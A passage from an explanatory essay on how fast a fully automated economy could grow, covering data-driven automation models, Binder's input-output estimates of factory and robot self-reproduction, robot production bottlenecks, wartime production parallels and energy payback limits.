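More efficient chips have not slowed this growth in demand. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. But computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so $1 million worth of new chips needs about as much power as $1 million worth of older ones did. Companies that double their spending on chips therefore need about twice as much power. In an automated economy, factories and robots would need electricity too.

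### Skills that come only from doing the work

Even with enough chips and power, an AI worker might not know how to do the job. Much of what an experienced nurse or mechanic knows is not written down. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI advanced quickly partly because developers found ways to use the vast amount of text on the internet, and that further progress may require data on what people learn at work. The economy produces such data only as fast as it does the work, so a million virtual researchers could run short of it however many chips they had.

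*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds a growth model around this idea. The economy consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Either way, doing a task produces data that makes machines more productive at it, so people's work helps machines replace them. Each additional amount of data helps less than the last.

With a fixed stock of machines, automation in the model can start quickly but always becomes slow eventually. If tasks are poor enough substitutes for one another, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, but the share left to people declines only as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, it would fall from 10 percent after ten years to 1 percent after a hundred. Machines could do these last tasks but are more valuable doing others. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that a fixed stock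 may approximate a period when supply chains prevent computing power from growing quickly, so a chip shortage would also slow the spread of automation to new tasks.

Data from one task can also help machines with another. In one version of the model, machines improve rapidly at a group of data-rich tasks, such as programming, but little of what they learn there is useful elsewhere. Stronger learning within the group can delay automation in the rest of the economy, because more of the machines work on those tasks instead.

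The result changes when people can save and build more machines. More machines do more work, which produces more data, which makes all machines more productive. In the earlier growth rate, sA − d, the output of each machine (A) now rises with total output. Neither data nor machines alone could make output infinite in a finite time, but Farboodi and colleagues prove that the two together do, even if data has steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

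Even if the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, that time can be long. In the earlier example, the economy saves 25 percent of output and grows by 7.5 percent a year. If every tenfold rise in output now raises A by 26 percent, output takes about 50 years to rise a thousandfold, by which time the stock is growing by 20 percent a year. The equation reaches infinity about 90 years from the start. The explosion would come sooner if machines learned faster from experience, but the proof doesn't include an estimate of how fast they learn.

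The proof also depends on the simplifying assumptions that all tasks are alike and that data from one is of no use in another. Farboodi and colleagues regard the second assumption as pessimistic, because sharing data between tasks would speed up learning. Other simplifications favour growth, namely that data never goes out of date, that enough of it makes a machine productive at any task, and that neither land nor energy limits output.

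In the model, every firm can also use all data for free. In reality, hospitals must protect patient records and companies keep their knowledge secret from competitors. An AI developer whose copies work for thousands of employers could pool some of what the copies learn, and Epoch AI expects such sharing to let AI workers gain knowledge much faster than people do. But employers would have to allow it, and some would be teaching an AI system that their competitors could also hire.

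## How fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves

Chips are one of thousands of products that an automated economy would have to make for itself. How fast it could grow depends on how many new machines of every kind the existing machines can build in a year. This number is A in the growth equation, which was set to 0.5 in the earlier examples. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates A from US government statistics on what each industry uses. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the full calculations in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

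### The fastest mix of industries

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. They list what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

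In the same period the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything. This is the maximum self-reproduction rate. The calculation requires three facts about each industry: what it uses up for each unit of output, how much capital it must hold for each unit of yearly output, and how quickly that capital wears out. For every product,

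output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

With consumption set to zero, everything left over becomes new capital. There is then one growth rate and one mix of industries at which the supply of every product keeps up with demand.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. A factory that makes one machine a year uses 0.2 units of energy and needs one machine as capital. A power plant that makes one unit of energy a year uses 0.1 units itself and needs two machines. Each year 10 percent of all machines wear out.

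To make 100 machines a year, the factories need 20 units of energy. The power plants use a tenth of what they generate, so they have to generate 22.2 units. This takes 100 machines in the factories and 44.4 in the power plants, or 144.4 in total. Of the 100 machines built each year, 14.4 replace worn-out ones and 85.6 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows by 85.6 ÷ 144.4, or 59 percent a year, and doubles in 1.2 years. This growth rate and all those below are continuous.

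Growth is fastest when 31 percent of the machines are in power plants. If half were, some energy would be wasted and growth would be 40 percent. If only a fifth were, the factories would sit idle part of the time for lack of energy, and growth would be 35 percent.

One capital-intensive industry can also slow down the rest. In the example, if a unit of energy required four machines instead of two, the power plants would hold 88.9 machines, and growth would fall to 43 percent. Doubling the capital needs of an industry that holds 31 percent of all capital thus reduces growth by about a quarter. Doubling the needs of an industry that holds 1 percent would hardly affect growth, provided the others could buy as much of its product as they needed.

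### The estimate from US data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats this calculation for 398 US industries, using tables for 2017, the latest with this much detail. Binder adds one industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres, and replaces all workers with these industries' products. Each replacement needs computing, and those that do physical work also need a robot body.

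The central estimate assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000. The body uses much the same parts as a car. Because the robot works around the clock, it replaces about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. It draws about a kilowatt of power, which costs less than $900 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

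The price is a forecast for mass-produced robots. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Binder cites reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. But the series puts the price of present humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The earlier case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much therefore in effect assumes that robots never become much cheaper than they are now.

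Even if a robot repays its price in six weeks, the economy would take longer than that to double, because robots need buildings, machine tools, steel and electricity to work with, and making these takes far more capital than making the robots. In the fastest-growing mix of output, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of the total. Construction rises from 5 to 20 percent, machinery from 1 to 17 percent, and basic metals from under 1 to 7 percent, while most consumer goods and services disappear. The calculation therefore depends heavily on whether AI can replace builders and machinists, and not on whether it can replace doctors or lawyers.

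The result also depends on how many hours the plants run. The Census Bureau asks US manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency if they worked day and night and stopped only for necessary maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to produce somewhat more than that, but less than the theoretical limit, at which no machine ever stops.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Growth at current hours | Growth at emergency hours | Growth with no stops | Doubling time at emergency hours |
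|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 61% | 85% | 138% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 56% | 79% | 126% | 0.9 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 51% | 70% | 120% | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to build and deliver | 45% | 59% | 95% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 23% | 32% | 57% | 2.2 years |

If everything is reinvested, the estimated growth rate is 59 to 95 percent a year, a doubling time of nine to about 14 months. The third row is a rough allowance for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels.

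The fourth row assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so a six-month average delay corresponds to a building that takes a year to finish. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Longer delays would slow growth, but it would still be far faster than it is today. If the average delay were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth at emergency hours would fall from 79 to 46 percent, before allowing for mining.

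Consumption makes a bigger difference. The last row uses standard estimates of how people weigh present against future consumption. Under those estimates, people reinvest between half and three fifths of the surplus left after replacing worn-out capital. People today consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested only a fifth of the surplus, growth would be roughly 12 to 19 percent a year, well below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

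Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow by 80 percent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years. This is a good reason to expect that heavy savers would eventually own most of the machines, but a weaker reason to expect high reinvestment at the start, when people with ordinary saving habits still own most of the capital.

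### How far the data can be trusted

To check whether the United States is unusual, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With free labour and current hours, growth ranges from 39 percent a year in Germany to 68 percent in France, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose even higher figures he attributes to faulty or misleading data. The average without those two is 54 percent, a doubling time of 1.3 years. The United States figure is also 54 percent, below the 61 percent in the table because the international data are divided into only 45 industries.

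The comparison makes it unlikely that the result is specific to American industry. But all 18 estimates use the same method, which assumes that a second set of factories would cost as much as the first and perform equally well. This assumption is reasonable for most manufacturing, since companies already build many similar plants.

The capital data are also coarse. The US government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets its group's average. An industry that needs far more capital than the rest of its group would therefore look easier to expand than it is. These errors would matter most in machinery and construction, which together account for more than a third of output in the fastest mix.

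How hard the machines can work is also uncertain. The table assumes that a machine lasts the same number of years whether it runs for 40 or 168 hours a week. If machines wore out in proportion to use, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency hours and 9 points lower if they never stopped. This correction is modest, and part of today's depreciation is obsolescence rather than wear, which would not occur in an economy with fixed technology.

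### Production methods designed for robots

The US tables cover factories built around human workers paid human wages. Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once companies redesign production for robots. In the third part of his series, he estimates how much faster, using only existing or past methods. All the figures in the next table are based on emergency hours, full reinvestment, and construction as fast as today's fastest examples.

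| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 68% | 12 months |
| No offices or other facilities for people | 88% | 9 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more robots per machine | 128–141% | 6 months |
| No facilities for people, and older methods for the most comparable goods | 112% | 7 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 169–184% | 5 months |

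The safest of these changes is to stop paying for things that only human workers need. A mine run by robots doesn't need locker rooms, driver's cabs, payroll systems or an office tower. The largest saving would come from offices and other commercial buildings.

Better management adds only a little. Manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile of their industry produce about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close a third of this gap, because the rest reflects differences in location and pricing, and measurement error.

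Shorter-lived equipment could matter more. At today's interest rates, a machine that lasts 30 years is worth building. But if the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold in that time, so the machine's later decades contribute almost nothing. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better, because the savings could go into other machines at once. How much cheaper it could be depends on the engineering of each type of equipment, and Binder's upper figures use estimates by the AI model Claude that are not based on measurements.

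Cheap robot labour would also make it worthwhile to use more workers and fewer machines. The size of this effect is very uncertain because economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, whereas in this scenario the cost of labour falls by more than 90 percent.

The maximum self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with expensive machinery. The machinery made each worker more productive but increased the capital needed to make each ton of steel. If workers cost almost nothing, an old mill with fifty workers and simple equipment can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. To estimate the effect of nearly free labor more concretely, Binder had a computer choose the best method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

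Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across decades. Comparisons are most reliable for goods such as electricity and metals, which statisticians can measure in kilowatt-hours or tons. For many kinds of machinery, the comparison had to use inflation-adjusted sales instead, and a dollar's worth of machine tools in 1987 is not clearly equivalent to a dollar's worth in 2017.

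His central estimate is growth of 100 to 200 percent a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower end is much better supported, because removing facilities for people and using the most comparable older methods are enough to reach it, while the faster end requires nearly all the uncertain changes to work together. The estimate also leaves out consumption, which would again roughly double the doubling time, and the depletion of minerals and fuels.

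Delays also become more important as growth accelerates. Suppose machines could produce 80 percent of their own value in new machines each year, but each new machine took six months to enter service. Growth would be 59 percent a year instead of 80. Doubling the machines' productivity would then raise growth only to 98 percent, because a six-month delay holds back a faster-growing economy more.

### Other routes to a similar figure

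Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates an initial doubling time of about a year using two simpler methods. The first compares US manufacturers' output with their capital. In 2022, the value they added to their materials was about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they turned all of that added value into more of the same kinds of buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less, though the time needed to build complex factories would lengthen it.

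The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But the price of a robot normally includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner usually spreads that cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, the factory's contribution to the price rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the current price.

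These estimates support Binder's less than they seem to, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second. They also describe their note as rough, and one passage gives the initial doubling time as a few years. The methods do show that the result follows mainly from the fact that factories produce goods worth a large fraction of their own capital every year, and doesn't depend on the details of a 398-industry model.

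Davidson and Hadshar place self-replicating factories in the second of three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. They suggest this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would make companies three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work after AI took over office jobs. The threefold gain looks optimistic next to Binder's assumption that AI could close only a third of the gap between the best plants and the average. This stage ends once people are working as efficiently as they can, because the number of workers is still fixed.

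In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before they become cheap enough to double the growth rate. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each. In the final stage, very small machines could assemble a wide range of products, and their number might double in days or weeks.

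Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, also expects doubling times to fall to months. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he argues that an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could, with good enough software, do the work of several factory workers and save enough in wages to pay for itself in well under a year. He concedes that rapid expansion would raise prices. The chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion, so it would have to charge far more to recover the whole investment within a year. He thinks AI labour would be valuable enough for customers to pay the higher prices.

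Shulman's estimates of a few months or less assume much better technology, and he cites living things as evidence that it is possible. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, using only sunlight and simple materials. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and a modern economy is extremely complex. Shulman answered that large animals reproduce slowly partly because they have to search for food and learn. Breeders have produced chickens that grow larger than wild adults in six weeks when food is plentiful, and an AI model has to learn something only once, and then its developer can copy it.

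The biological examples show that physics permits rapid reproduction. They don't help much in estimating how soon engineers could build factories and robots that reproduce quickly, since duckweed doesn't need mines or lithography machines. Some steps in current production also take a fixed amount of time, such as the roughly 90 days an advanced chip spends in the plant. That delay would be minor if the economy doubled every year but major if it doubled every month.

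Shulman also says a sceptic would have to believe that solar panels, robots and factories are already close to the best that physics allows. Even then, he says, the machine economy might take one, two or four years to double. Binder's figures for present technology are mostly in the lower half of that range, so even someone who expects no further inventions would need another reason to expect slow growth, most obviously that machines might not be able to do the work.

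### What robots can do now

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because every figure above is based on the assumption of full automation.

Binder argues that capable robots would follow from AGI. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require an understanding of space and motion, so an AI system that could do all of them should be able to control a machine. He sees the machines themselves as less of a problem than the lack of a cheap, intelligent operator. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s.

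The history of remote control partly supports him. People have done skilled work through machines, but employers found this worthwhile only in places where a person could not go. This history therefore doesn't show that a remotely operated machine, even with an excellent operator, can match the speed and cost of an ordinary plumber or builder.

Recent tests show progress in robot control. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind tested more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent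 faster.

DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bulk containers into others in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

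This is real factory work, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But it is one narrow task, and DeepMind described it as a proof of concept. The company did not publish the number of attempts, the time the robot took, or the speed of the line, so outsiders cannot compare the robot's cost with a person's. A 96 percent success rate is also low for a long job. If a job had 20 steps, and the robot succeeded at each one 96 percent of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish the job only 44 percent of the time.

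General-purpose models can also control robots, which bears more directly on Binder's argument. He points out that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. These models provide high-level control, while the finer movements come from training on recordings of people operating machines remotely. Today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This evidence only partly supports his argument, because the dexterity depends on data about physical tasks as well as a model's skill at remote work.

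General physical labour is still a long way from this. In the fastest-growing economy, a fifth of output would be construction, where every site is different and the ground is uneven. Robots would also have to repair mining equipment, wire buildings, maintain furnaces and fix one another. None of the tasks described above is work of this kind. But companies could redesign tasks to suit robots that don't look or work like people, as they already do when they install welding arms in car plants. Self-driving excavators may arrive before a humanoid that can use a shovel.

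Until robots can do such work, people could do it under the direction of AI systems. Shulman expects this to allow a large expansion, but the expansion would stop once everyone able to do physical work was doing it.

A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doubts that humanoid robots are anywhere close to what is needed, and expects that even after a working prototype exists, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The contributor points to self-driving taxis, which work but are still spreading slowly because companies need time to build factories and get permits.

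This forecast is closer to Binder's than it sounds. Forethought estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, which is one every year over ten years or one every two years over twenty. The number of robots of all kinds in the world last took six years to double, so even the sceptical forecast implies a large acceleration. The sceptic and Binder disagree more about when a robot good enough to copy will exist than about how quickly industry could then copy it.

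## How long the switch from today's economy would take

If robots able to do all physical work went on sale tomorrow, output would still take several years to double, because a doubling time of about a year applies only to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals, buildings and power. Machinery is about 1 percent of US output today, against 17 percent in the mix of output that grows fastest. A country has to use its few existing machine-tool makers to equip new ones, because more spending cannot by itself turn restaurants and hospitals into machine-tool makers.

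### A small automated sector in a large economy

A simple way to estimate the delay is to treat the automated economy as a new sector inside the old one. Investors give it a share f of GDP each year, and it reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows at a continuous rate g from its own production, and the outside money adds to it:

yearly change in K = g × K + f × GDP

If the old economy's GDP stays constant and the new sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is (f × GDP ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1), where e is about 2.718. Each unit of yearly output requires v units of capital. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old one, which happens when K reaches v × GDP. Solving for t gives

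years until output doubles = ln(1 + g × v ÷ f) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take g = 0.59, the estimate for emergency hours with building delays, and v = 2. If f is 13 percent, about what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, then g × v ÷ f is 9.1. The logarithm of 10.1 is 2.31, and dividing by 0.59 gives 3.9 years. If f is only 0.1 percent, the answer is 12 years.

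| Share of GDP invested each year | Years to double if g = 30 percent | If g = 59 percent | If g = 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 percent | 13.7 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 21 | 12 | 8 |

Binder gets about five years and about twelve years from the same formula. US buildings and equipment are worth roughly $50 trillion, so v is closer to 2.5 than to 2. With v at 2.5, the formula gives 4.3 and 12.4 years.

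The amount of outside investment has little effect on how long the switch takes. At a growth rate of 59 percent, the new sector's own production overtakes outside investment after 14 months, whatever the size of that investment. Cutting the investment to a tenth delays the switch by less than four years. A single determined country or a group of large companies could therefore start the switch without the rest of society taking part.

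The formula gives too favorable a result for the 13 percent case. If all physical investment went to the new sector, nobody would replace the old economy's worn-out roads and machines, and its output would slowly fall. The formula also assumes that investors can always buy the machines they want at today's prices, which is doubtful when machine tools are in short supply.

### Industry by industry

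Binder models the shortage directly, using 71 US industries that can each produce only as much as their existing plants allow. A planner decides at every moment which industries get the new capital. Consumption, imports and exports stay at today's level, and everything above that goes into growth. What the planner ultimately wants to produce hardly matters, because over a long enough period the quickest way to get a great many shoes, for example, is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to shoes at the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

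Industries in such an economy double at different times. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them now, and construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on, because they are already large, which leaves less slack to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as his measure of the whole economy because everything needs energy, so his results are more cautious than if he had counted robots or machine tools.

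With plants running at current hours, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 1.9 years later. At emergency hours, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then, the economy is growing almost as fast as the model allows. Free labour would shorten the first doubling at current hours only from 4.3 years to 4.1. Longer hours help much more, but in the model every plant can run around the clock from the start, when there are hardly any robots and people would have to work the extra shifts.

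These figures also assume that a new plant starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. The table, which uses emergency hours throughout, adds a building delay and a limit on saving.

| Largest share of output that people save | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, with consumption at today's level | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
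| 50 percent | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3.3 |

(Each entry gives the time to the first doubling of utilities, then the additional time to the second.)

Whether half a year is realistic depends on where the factories are built. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, the usual example of speed, took 168 working days, or about eight months, from permits to finished plant, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. The Shanghai government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) implies that the same factory took a year from groundbreaking to full operation, and reports nine months for a battery plant that Tesla later built in the same district. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production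 Scale Up?* (2026), a study for Epoch AI, finds that most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months and that comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more.

An average delay of half a year corresponds to a year of construction, so the middle column of the table describes an economy that builds everything, including power plants, about as fast as China builds factories. The right-hand column is closer to the usual Western pace. Robots that work at night could speed up construction, but only once there are many of them.

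### Why more saving and old buildings help so little

Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't shorten the switch. Beyond that point, the limit is how quickly the machinery, metal and construction industries can expand, and extra savings would only add to demand for the same cement and machine tools. For the same reason, capping savings at 50 percent lengthens the first doubling by only 0.2 years.

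Low saving is more of a problem. If people kept consuming 80 percent of output, roughly as they do now, utilities would take nearly six years to double even without building delays. A half-year building delay adds 1.5 years in the 30 percent case, so about seven years is a fair guess at today's saving rate. Binder's summary estimate of four to five years for the first doubling therefore depends on people saving considerably more than they do today. That could happen without people changing their habits if most of the new income went to owners of capital, who save a larger share of it.

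Binder lets the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and recover part of their value as construction work, machinery and electronics. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large part, utilities would double at most a few months sooner. Most buildings and machines are already meeting people's needs, and much of what an automated economy could spare is housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories. Putting off purchases of new cars and refrigerators would also help little, because durable goods are less than 2 percent of consumption.

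### How quickly companies could make robots

At $30,000 per robot, Binder's model has about 20 million robots in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, and the number then doubles about once a year. If each robot does the work of four full-time employees, the first 20 million could replace 80 million people. They would cost about $600 billion, or about 1% of the $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment.

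Denain and Rivière start from the parts that go into a robot. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust that pace because the numbers are tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms are a mature industry, and their production was doubling only every eight years.

Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, are scarce. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Existing expansion plans would allow 1.5 to 3 million a year by 2030. If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the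 end of 2030. In their example, demand jumps at the end of 2027, and companies spend much of the first year building factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and at most 120,000 people to run them.

Binder considers this roughly in line with his own robot numbers. If production reached 10 million a year after three years and doubled in the fourth, the world would have about 20 to 30 million humanoids by the end of that year. But his model covers only the United States, so the United States would need most of the world's robots. Denain and Rivière, however, assume that people run the factories and leave out the help robots could give in building more robots.

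Others expect much faster growth. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd bases his estimate on the weight of the cars made each year, which is 90 million cars at about 1,500 kilograms each. If carmakers converted their plants to make 80-kilogram robots and lost half their capacity, they could make almost a billion robots a year. He thinks they might reach that rate in less than five years. Without the car plants, he calculates that production would take about 17 years to reach a billion a year, even if it doubled every year.

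Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers, so a billion robots would need 6 billion, about 2,000 times current output. Todd himself warns that a specialised part could become the bottleneck. A commenter on a repost of *How quickly could robots scale up* makes a bolder guess, that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Starting from 16,000 a year, production would have to double 16 times, about once every three weeks. Every factory in these comparisons took far longer than three weeks to build, so the guess depends on production methods that don't yet exist.

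### What wartime production achieved

The closest historical parallel is the United States in the Second World War. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* (1996) records that American factories built 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, a doubling about every 15 months. Tank production rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, aircraft output doubled in each of the first three years and peaked in March 1944.

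Total output grew far more slowly. Industrial production doubled between 1939 and 1945, but it started from a depressed level. From 1941 to 1945 it rose by only 25 percent, less than half the rise from 1921 to 1925. The Institute for National Strategic Studies denies there was a production miracle. The weapons came from converting existing industry and from government money for new plants, as war spending rose from under 2 percent of national output to 40 percent.

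Binder's model has the same pattern, with a few small industries multiplying while the whole economy takes years to double. But the war economy eventually ran short of people. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, and manufacturers had already hired more than 6 million additional workers. An automated economy would not face that limit, but it would face the war's earlier shortages, first of factories and machine tools and then of materials. Companies also needed time to gain experience. Ford knew more about mass production than almost any other company, yet its Willow Run bomber plant produced very little in its first two years.

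Denain and Rivière use such cases to estimate how much a surge in demand speeds up production. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. US fighter production, for instance, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Applying these multipliers to mature kinds of robot gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. But their cases vary widely. Production of small drones in the Ukraine war sped up much less, and American synthetic rubber, which hardly existed before the Second World War, grew 4.65-fold a year but still took four years to become an industry.

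### Markets instead of a planner

Binder's planner knows from the first day what the economy will need years later, whereas in a market, prices would have to guide investment. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

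World War II is an awkward precedent for this switch because the conversion to military production did not happen through the market alone. Tassava writes in a history of the wartime economy that executives in many industries resisted converting because they feared losing customers to competitors that did not. American Heritage magazine attributes the eventual output to a temporary change from a free market to central planning, in which the War Production Board allocated all vital resources.

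Robot makers already have a milder form of this problem. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers won't build dedicated production lines because too few people buy humanoids, and few people buy them because the parts for one cost $30,000 to $150,000. A planner would simply order the production lines, but in a market some company has to be willing to lose money first.

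In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) gives a reason why investors might hold back across the whole economy. In his model, AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot. Their saving lowers interest rates, and the lower rates can sustain an economy with far more capital than today's. But the economy never reaches that state if investors price everything rationally while capital is low. The switch needs a period of optimistic valuations, and the capital built during it can last even if valuations later fall.

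The more profitable the robots are, the less serious these obstacles would be. A carmaker in 1940 had to give up a good business for uncertain military orders. A company that could recover the cost of a $30,000 robot in six weeks would buy one without a government order or a bubble. Poor coordination therefore seems most likely to cause delay early on, while robots are expensive and do only some jobs well. Lack of foresight would remain a problem for longer, because someone has to start building power plants before the factories that will use them exist.

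### If automation arrives gradually

The model also treats every job as automatable from the first day, but real robots would start out worse. In the debate published by Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. On Binder's figures, a robot does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so one with $150,000 in parts has to last at least thirty weeks to cover their cost. A robot that broke down for good after a week would not earn back even $30,000. Repairs could keep it working, but people would have to do them at first.

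A gradual start could also leave less to do later, because factories and power plants could already multiply in the first of Forethought's three stages, when AI directs human workers. Lee thinks AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them. The war gives an idea of how far people can shift an economy before then. Manufacturing's share of the American workforce rose from 19 to 26 percent in five years.

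If former office workers spent the years before capable robots arrived building machine tools and power plants, the economy would by then be much closer to the fastest-growing mix, and the first doubling after that could take less than four years. China would have a head start, since it already invests about 40 percent of its output and makes more than half of the world's steel. But the whole switch, counted from the first AI able to do office work, would take longer than the model's four or five years, because it would include the years engineers needed to make the robots good enough.

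## Energy, materials and the physical ceiling on growth

Electricity was the slowest important industry to double in Binder's model of the switch, because power plants need so much capital. Power plants also take energy to build, which limits growth no matter how much people save. An energy system's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

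Suppose an economy runs on such panels and uses all their output to make more of them. Each panel provides the energy for a tenth of a new panel every day, so the number of panels grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about seven days. In general,

fastest possible growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

The shortest doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels help make others as soon as they are in place. Any energy that goes to homes or other industries slows growth.

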